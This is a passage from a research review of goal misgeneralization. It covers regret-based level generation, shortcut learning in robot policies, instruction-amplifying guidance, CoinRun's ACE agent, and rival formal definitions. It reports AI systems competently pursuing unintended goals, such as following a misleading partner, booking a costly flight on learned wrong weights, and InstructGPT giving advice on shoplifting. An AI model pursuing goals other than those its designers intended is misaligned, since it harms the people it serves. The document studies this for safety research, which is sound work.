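In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than the fixed mixture, which exposed a weakness in the estimate. Suppose the best route in a level opens three chests, but the agent, distracted by keys, has never opened more than one. The recorded maximum is then one, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary discards the level the agent most needs to practice. In levels with few chests, the agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance and so correct the estimate.

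Extra training only partly substitutes for an adversary. In the game with the dish, agents trained on a fixed mixture with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped preferring the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not match the results of 200 million steps with most adversaries. Training with an adversary took about twice as long for the same number of steps.

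The share of distinguishing levels an agent needs also depends on how prominent the correlate is. The agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. When the researchers reduced the dish to a single copy, even the fixed mixture worked fairly well with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies made the fixed mixture much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversaries. CoinRun's 2% therefore can't be used as a general guide to how many such levels are enough.

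### Connecting collections of robot data

Robot developers can rarely generate any situation on demand, so they mostly combine demonstrations from many laboratories, each with its own robot, tables and cameras. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied the largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million episodes. Its parts vary little internally and hardly overlap. When three policies trained on the collection were told in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, they all went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs in only one of the parts.

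Let *u* be what matters for the task, such as the requested object, and *v* something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. The researchers measure how closely the two are linked by

*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)),

which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sets of data with no objects or viewpoints in common, this equals

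4 / (*D* + 4),

where *D* adds up the variety of objects and viewpoints within each set, in bits. If each set has one object and one viewpoint, *D* is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four of both, equally common and freely combined, *D* is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33.

That fall makes the data look better than they are, because any viewpoint still shows which set an episode comes from and so rules out half of the objects. Variety within the sets weakens the shortcut, but only sharing objects or viewpoints between the sets can remove it.

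Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one object seen from one viewpoint and a second object seen from another, then asked for each object from the viewpoint paired with the other. The robot succeeded in 20% of trials. Human judges rated its tendency to do the task that matched the viewpoint at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the tendency fell to 0.

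The original correlation remained after the third object was added, because each of the first two still appeared from only one viewpoint. The robot must therefore have applied what it learned from the third object to the others. The additional data could have helped for other reasons, but the researchers got a similar, though smaller, improvement without new demonstrations. They used an image-generating model to produce each scene from the other viewpoint, which raised success to 55% and cut the tendency to 0.15.

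More variety can also reduce success. In simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA, a small VLA, dropped to zero success on new combinations of task and viewpoint, because every viewpoint now identified a single task.

All these repairs require someone to know the correlate. A person who doesn't suspect that viewpoint is the correlate has no reason to film the third object from both sides. For Open X-Embodiment as a whole, Xing and colleagues show that policies use shortcuts but do not identify which ones.

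### More instructions for the same scene

When an instruction competes with a familiar scene, the corresponding fix is to record several tasks in each scene. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) added 59 tasks to LIBERO's scenes by changing the object, its destination, the description of its position or the action. π0.5 completed 93.8% of trials on 40 original tasks but 21.4% on the new ones. When only the destination in the instruction changed, π0.5 failed all 260 trials.

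Hou and Zhao then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of some of the new tasks. The table gives its success on the new tasks included in each training run.

| Training tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The first row is weak evidence about whether the robot follows instructions, because a robot trained on one task can memorize it. The next two rows show that the new demonstrations lose most of their effect when mixed with many old ones. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the share of training spent on the five new tasks fell from about five sixths to about one eighth.

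Training on 16 new tasks together with the 40 original ones did not make the robot better at following new instructions in general. Its success on the 43 new tasks left out of training was about 20% before and about 18% after. The second figure is estimated from the overall score, because Hou and Zhao give no separate score for those tasks in this run. Success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

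The run with five new and 40 original tasks gives a more direct comparison, since all five new tasks came from the Spatial suite. Success on the new Goal tasks fell from 30.0% to 27.2%, and on the new Object tasks from 37.7% to 37.0%. Within the Spatial suite, success on the untrained tasks seems to have risen slightly, from about 7% to perhaps 11 or 12%.

These results do not show that such data cannot work. After training on the 16 new tasks alone, the robot failed at most of them, so it had not learned them properly. Hou and Zhao also used a restricted form of fine-tuning and recorded only success, so we cannot tell whether the robot went to the usual object or chose the right one and mishandled it. To collect this kind of data, a developer must know that the scene predicts the task, but need not know which feature of the scene the robot relies on.

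### Amplifying the instruction at run time

Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy as it is and change how it chooses movements. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes each movement twice, once with the instruction and once from the images alone. It treats the difference as the effect of the instruction and enlarges it:

*a* = *a*(images) + ω · (*a*(images and instruction) − *a*(images)).

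With ω = 1, the formula returns the ordinary policy. Suppose the soup is at 0 cm, the milk is at 10 cm, and the robot is told to get the milk. The arm would go to 0 cm from the images alone. With the instruction and ω = 1, it would go to 4 cm, still nearer the soup. With ω = 1.5 it goes to 6 cm, which is nearer the milk, and with ω = 3 it overshoots to 12 cm. If the instruction had moved the arm by only 0.5 cm, even ω = 3 would leave it beside the soup.

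The image-only movement can come from the same policy given an empty instruction, which requires no extra training, or from a second policy trained without instructions. The researchers set ω to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene. The table shows LIBERO-CF averages, in percent, before and after guidance with a second policy.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Completed requested task | Completed usual task |
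|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 → 11.3 | 83.6 → 65.4 | 0.4 → 2.1 | 78.6 → 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 → 37.3 | 63.0 → 52.0 | 9.6 → 10.4 | 45.0 → 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 → 46.3 | 65.6 → 52.2 | 13.2 → 21.7 | 60.9 → 36.2 |

The version without a second policy helped less, raising π0.5's completion of the requested task to 16.8%.

Every figure moves in the right direction, but guidance reduces completion of the usual task more than it increases completion of the requested one. With guidance, π0.5 completed the usual task 24.7 percentage points less often and the requested task only 8.5 points more often. The share of trials in which it completed neither rose from at least 25.9% to at least 42.1%. All three policies still touched the usual object more often than the requested one, and OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the requested tasks in the CF-Object suite, as before.

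Fang and colleagues also tried the standard recipe from image generation, which randomly removes the instruction during training so that one network can work with or without it. In the CF-Spatial suite, π0.5's rate of contact with the requested object fell from 39.3% to 9.5%, even with guidance. The researchers think training without instructions weakened the instruction's influence.

On a real robot, guidance also added to the benefit of new demonstrations. Fang and colleagues kept the 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and varied the number of demonstrations of each alternative task from zero to two. Over four alternative tasks with ten trials each, π0.5 succeeded as follows.

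| Demonstrations of each alternative | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations against 20 were enough for more than half of the trials. Hou and Zhao used about 50 per task and gained less from each. This may be partly because Fang and colleagues updated the whole network, but the robots and tasks also differed.

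Guidance can be used without identifying the correlate, as long as the correlate is somewhere in the images. But it depends on the instruction pushing the arm in the right direction, which didn't happen in Zhang and colleagues' test with the moved soup. It also can't add a skill that the policy lacks. The second policy nearly doubles memory use and raises the time to compute a series of movements from 80 to about 133 milliseconds.

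### Learning from levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent, ACE, continues learning in the test environment, where the coin has moved, but receives no rewards there. It first trains on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explores 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mostly to the right, and saves images from the first 50 steps of each level.

These images show coins without end walls, which the training levels lacked. ACE compares them with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and builds two reward functions that both fit the training data. One corresponds to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each function and picks the right one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of a reward. A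 "prudent" version optimizes the average of the two functions instead of asking a person to choose.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues measure progress from the script, which the standard agent beats by only 3.6 percentage points and ACE beats by 16.2. ACE's margin is more than four times as large, but that ratio overstates the improvement because the standard agent's margin is so small. ACE collected the coin in 12.6 percentage points more levels than the standard agent and still missed it in 28.3% of levels.

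In some of those misses, the agent may have died on the way to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues do not include an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, which would show how many misses were avoidable. They do show ACE turning back for a coin in a level where the standard agent keeps jumping against the end wall.

Nobody has to name the correlate before training. The person only has to recognize the intended goal when the two candidates appear side by side, which is much easier than listing everything that might have accompanied the coin. But ACE needs images in which the coin and the end of the level are in different places, and one of its two candidates must be the intended goal. CoinRun has an obvious pair of candidates, whereas a robot's scene might have dozens. The algorithm that constructs the candidates is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how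 well it would work in such scenes.

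## When a result counts as goal misgeneralization

A person could choose between ACE's two reward functions at a glance, because anyone can see that a game with a coin in it is about the coin. Researchers who call a result goal misgeneralization rely on the same kind of judgement, together with several claims about the agent. The inference has four premises:

1. The agent stayed competent in the new situation.
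2. It did badly by the intended goal.
3. Pursuit of some other goal explains its behaviour best.
4. The intended goal was determinate, meaning that it gave a verdict on the new situation as well as on training.

The first premise holds in most but not all trials of the main experiments. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, usually completed the scene's old task in LIBERO-CF. But π0 touched neither the requested object nor the usual one in at least a third of its CF-Object trials, and the contact scores don't show that it was competently pursuing anything in those trials.

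The second premise needs a reference point. Researchers usually compare an agent with the best possible result, but an agent can fall short of that without doing harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing it instead with the baseline value, the value that results if nobody deploys an agent. By that standard, a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is merely useless, since an idle agent would also get no reward. A robot that puts soup in the basket when asked for milk does slightly worse than an idle one, because someone now has to take the soup out.

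The third and fourth premises cause most of the disagreement, and the formal definitions differ mainly in how they handle them.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their definition from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others on telling agents from devices. An agent, in this sense, acts so as to collect some reward *R*. A device follows a fixed rule *d* that turns observations into actions, with no aim. The definition compares how well the two ideas explain a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Since an observer knows neither *R* nor *d*, each explanation averages over all the candidates:

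*p*(agent)(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) · η(*R*), summed over rewards *R*

*p*(device)(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) · η(*d*), summed over devices *d*.

Here η is a prior, the weight that each candidate gets before anyone has seen the behaviour. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

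η(*R* | τ) ∝ *p*(τ | *R*) · η(*R*).

The priors are essential because any policy is itself a device, and no explanation predicts the policy's behaviour better than the policy itself. A device explanation is rejected only because such a specific rule has a very low prior probability.

The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted four kinds of trajectory rather than training agents, and checked whether the calculation classified each kind as expected. The candidate goals were all the accessible squares, plus the true goal wherever it was. The devices could detect only whether the square ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

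| Scripted trajectory | −log *p*(agent) | −log *p*(device) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If these are natural logarithms, the path to the old place is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The wandering trajectory, which imitates a capability failure, is classified as a device. The second and fourth rows have the same classification, and only the low reward shows that the second is a failure.

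These results confirm that the calculation gives sensible answers for behaviour designed to be clear-cut. They are weaker evidence that it would do so for trained networks, which can respond to far more than the type of square in front of them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is of limited practical use, because choosing a sensible prior over goals is generally hard and the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They did not do the calculation for CoinRun, the mazes or the keys and chests. For those games they proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour they saw, and considered it enough that a plausible goal existed.

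### Whether the agent could have done better

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without priors, using the simpler ideas of capability and consistency with a goal. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can learn the task there quickly compared with learning it from scratch, for instance through a little fine-tuning or a better prompt. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting, the model is capable of what the intended goal requires but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

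This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Unlike the agents-and-devices version, it also covers systems that learn without reward. It adds the condition that the model must have been capable of pursuing the intended goal. Otherwise, the result is a capability failure.

The main example is an agent that visits coloured spheres. Other researchers had trained this agent without designing it to fail. It moved through a 32-by-32-metre simulated area containing obstacles and five target spheres. It received a reward for each sphere visited in the right order and a penalty for each wrong one, and its inputs included the reward it had just received. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present and could vanish partway through, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. Following the partner earned no reward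 in itself, although the agent also had a side task of predicting where the partner was.

The agent got stuck when its view was upside down, so that case fails the first premise. When its partner always led it wrong, the agent kept following despite the penalties and did far worse than a random policy. "Follow the partner" describes that behaviour very well.

Shah and colleagues' own extra condition is harder to confirm. Ideally, the agent would follow the partner to the first wrong sphere, register the penalty and then search for the right order alone. They list two capabilities for this agent, moving through the environment and imitating another agent, and neither amounts to searching by trial and error. They argue that the agent could in principle detect its mistakes, since it receives the penalties as input, but they do not report whether a little tuning on misleading partners would teach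 it to do so. Episodes without a partner may have given it some practice.

The condition about another goal also needs a limit, because any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal "behave exactly like that". Shah and colleagues therefore chose examples in which the model scores close to the maximum on a non-trivial task. Their game with monsters and shields is a borderline case, because agents trained on short episodes ended up somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while monsters are around", matching neither exactly.

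### What an ambiguous environment proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a third definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, as part of an argument about whether training can make AI systems report their beliefs honestly. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. Two goals diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for the second does very badly on the first. An agent misgeneralizes if it acts optimally for the training goal in training but, in new situations, acts optimally for a different goal and does very badly on the training goal.

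Their lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof is short, and the invented corridor with two balls is enough to follow it:

1. Take an agent that acts optimally for "go to the room that matches the code", whatever the layout.
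2. In training the named ball is always in that room, so the agent also acts optimally for "touch the named ball".
3. The method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, so it may produce this one.
4. When the experimenter swaps the balls, the agent goes to the wrong ball every time.

The lemma proves that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The result depends mostly on the assumption in the third step, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, as far as the developers know, the training method might return either agent. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others. For example, almost none of the maze agents trained on a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though the training mazes never penalized that preference.

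Taken literally, the definition is also too broad. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so even an agent that just circles in the corridor is "optimal for another goal". The lemma doesn't have this problem, because its second goal must agree with the first throughout training and then diverge from it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead uses a one-sided condition, under which a level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Suppose the cheese lies on the only route to the corner. A mouse that stops at the cheese satisfies the cheese goal but not the corner goal, so the two goals do not have the same best policies. But a mouse heading for the corner still gets the cheese, and training on that level gives it no reason to change, so the one-sided condition describes the pressure on the agent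 more accurately.

### "Move right" may be only a habit

The CoinRun agent ran through a permeable end wall and kept going, so the wall was not its destination. It may have had no destination and only learned to press right and to jump when something was in the way.

This objection carries weight under the agents-and-devices definition, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a trajectory runs straight to the right along an open row of the grid. A device needs only one rule to produce it, which is to step right if the square ahead is empty. A device assigns one of four moves to each of four kinds of square, so there are 4⁴ = 256 devices, and a quarter of them contain that rule. Of up to 400 candidate goal squares, only the one at the end of the run explains the path equally well. The device explanation therefore has a prior of 1/4 against 1/400 and is favored by a factor of about 100. A real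 CoinRun level requires more rules, for gaps and enemies, but those rules need not involve a destination either, so the best-known example of goal misgeneralization might fail the formal definition published with it.

The objection has little force under Shah and colleagues' definition. Reaching the end of a CoinRun level is a non-trivial task, the agent does it well, and the definition requires nothing more about the agent's inner workings. The objection also matters little in practice, because a competent habit takes an agent to the wrong place just as reliably as a goal does.

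The two descriptions still predict different behaviour if the environment changes further. An agent with a destination should find a way round a new obstacle, even if it has to go left first, whereas an agent with a habit should get stuck. The maze results are stronger evidence of a destination, because no fixed direction leads to the corner of every maze. The sphere-visiting agent likewise followed its partner along a new path in every episode.

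### Training that never separated the goals

If the coin was always at the end of the level during training, nothing in the agent's experience favoured the coin as the goal, so it seems unfair to say that the agent learned the wrong goal.

The CoinRun agent drew no faulty conclusion from its evidence. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to work out someone's reward from their behaviour but cannot tell two rewards apart while both lead to the same behaviour. Calling the agent's behaviour wrong means that it differs from what the designers wanted, and they can have wanted something that training did not convey.

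In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant books flights for Alice, and its goal is written out as three weights, on a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. Her two past bookings were both non-stop night flights, chosen over alternatives with one stop. Those choices fit her weights, but they also fit 1, −5 and 2, which the assistant happens to learn. It then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 8. They score −4 and −11 by Alice's weights but 4 and 10 by the assistant's, so it books the expensive night flight. Alice would certainly call the booking wrong, though the assistant's weights fitted everything it had seen. Because the goal is explicit, the error can't be attributed to habit or faulty perception.

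A result counts as goal misgeneralization only if someone intended the agent to pursue a particular goal. In CoinRun, the game's rule sets that goal, because it still rewards reaching the coin wherever it lies. In the maze with a yellow gem and a red line, the training rule rewarded yellow lines, and the test contained none, so the rule doesn't determine which object the agent should choose. Langosco and colleagues therefore say the agent has misgeneralized "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Without that stipulation, the experiment measures how the agent generalizes but doesn't show an error.

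Sometimes the standard is unclear even to the people who did the training. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The answer seems harmful, but OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of it. Shah and colleagues asked one of the developers, who guessed that the ratings of such answers had been inconsistent, and they did not decide whether it was goal misgeneralization.

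The objection also doesn't apply to every experiment. In the game with monsters, agents trained on short episodes earned rewards for apples but never for shields. Collecting shields worked well enough during training, even though the rewards provided evidence for the intended goal.

### An object that the agent did not perceive

An agent must be able to recognize the coin before we can say that it prefers the end of the level. In the colour experiment, about half of the red lines disappeared when the game scaled down the image, and a coin in the middle of a level may be nearly as hard for a network to identify as those lines were.

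Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, failing to recognize the goal object may be how an agent comes to pursue something else, so they do not treat it as a rival explanation. Their opening example of goal misgeneralization is an agent that might not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place and competently goes to the wrong position.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the agent could quickly learn to do. When Zhang and colleagues blocked one pathway in π0.5, its reaches to the moved object more than doubled without any further training, so it already had most of what the task required but had not been using it. The same treatment produced no such reaches in π0. The two robots fail the same test in nearly the same way, but π0.5's failure counts as a wrong goal and π0's as a missing skill, unless a little fine-tuning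 would restore π0's link between the name and the object.

### One agent is not a training method

Maze agents that differed only in their random seed preferred different objects, so a result from one agent may be specific to its seed. One agent is enough to show that a training method can produce a wrong goal, and the lemma of Friedl and colleagues establishes no more than that. Showing that the method usually does so requires many agents.

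The main results come from different numbers of trained agents. Langosco and colleagues report that each of their failures recurred across several training seeds. The tests with misleading partners used 100 random seeds for each kind of partner, but those seeds varied the test episodes of a single existing agent. In the game with monsters, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight. This makes the average steadier but removes the agents that would show how much the outcome varies. They also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary training.

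### A forced choice measures preference

Conflict trials record which cue an agent follows when cues disagree. Burgert and colleagues argue, for image classifiers, that this is different from how much a network relies on each cue. A network may follow one cue in a conflict because it is conspicuous, but depend on another for ordinary pictures. They therefore weakened one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut pictures into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, although the networks had followed texture in the conflict images.

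Weakening cues is also an imperfect test, because shuffling an image may simply do more damage than smoothing it. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a fixed set of simple image measurements to build an index of how much an alteration reduces the differences between categories. They compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at equal values of the index. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. This reverses the conclusion about reliance, at least for these two alterations, but does not affect the distinction between reliance and preference.

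The result also depends on which labels the networks can choose from. On the original conflict images, Kim and colleagues found that standard networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time when they could choose among all their labels. With only a preselected set of labels, they named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%. Based on these averages, shape's share of the answers that matched either cue rises from 16% to 40%, even though the images and networks are the same.

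Reliance and preference also differ in agents. π0 lost most of its success in LIBERO's Object suite when its instruction was left empty, which suggests that it relied heavily on the words. Yet when Fang and colleagues asked for a different object in such scenes, π0 rarely touched it. "π0 ignores its instruction" would be a poor summary of these two results, even if the empty instruction also impaired π0 somewhat in general.

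Preference is often the right thing to measure for goal misgeneralization, because the concern is what an agent does when the goal and the correlate disagree, as they do in a conflict trial. But following the correlate in such a trial doesn't show that the agent never learned the goal. Researchers are most likely to make this mistake when the first touch ends the episode.

### What an instruction settles

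An explicit goal input largely answers the objection that training never separated the goals. "Pick up the milk" has a public meaning that does not depend on which groceries were moved in the demonstrations, so a robot that fetches the soup has done the wrong thing, even if nobody stipulates what the designers intended. An arbitrary code, like "red" in the corridor, has no such meaning.

Changing the instruction also helps test perception. If changing only the instruction sometimes makes the robot pick up the milk, the robot can evidently see the carton. A table with six groceries restricts the robot's choice less than a maze with two objects, since the robot can go to a third object or to none.

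Giving a robot instructions does not remove variation between training runs. Different fine-tuned versions of π0.5 followed instructions at quite different rates in nearly the same test. Instructions also don't show that the robot has a goal. The robot was trained to reproduce recorded movements, and it does so when it moves the soup at a table where every demonstration moved the soup. This behavior can be described as pursuing the soup or as imitating what people did at that table.

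It is also unclear whether one mistake by a language model counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate arithmetic expressions by asking for any unknown values and then giving the answer. Each of the ten worked examples in the prompt had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still asked a redundant question first, such as what 6 was. This was plainly wrong under the written instruction, but it is much less clear whether the model had acquired the goal of asking at least one question or was copying the pattern of the ten example dialogues, which all began with a question.

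Both readings qualify under their definition, and they list the sphere-visiting agent's unintended goal as imitating a demonstration. Imitation counts as a goal under the agents-and-devices definition only if no simple rule from scene to movement explains the behaviour equally well. π0.5 adjusted its reach when Chen and colleagues shifted an object by 10 cm, which is some evidence against the crudest rule, replaying a fixed movement. But the adjustment was small, and many demonstrations contain similar ones. A robot would be much harder to describe as an imitator if it moved an obstacle out of the way to get at the soup when no demonstration had included an obstacle.
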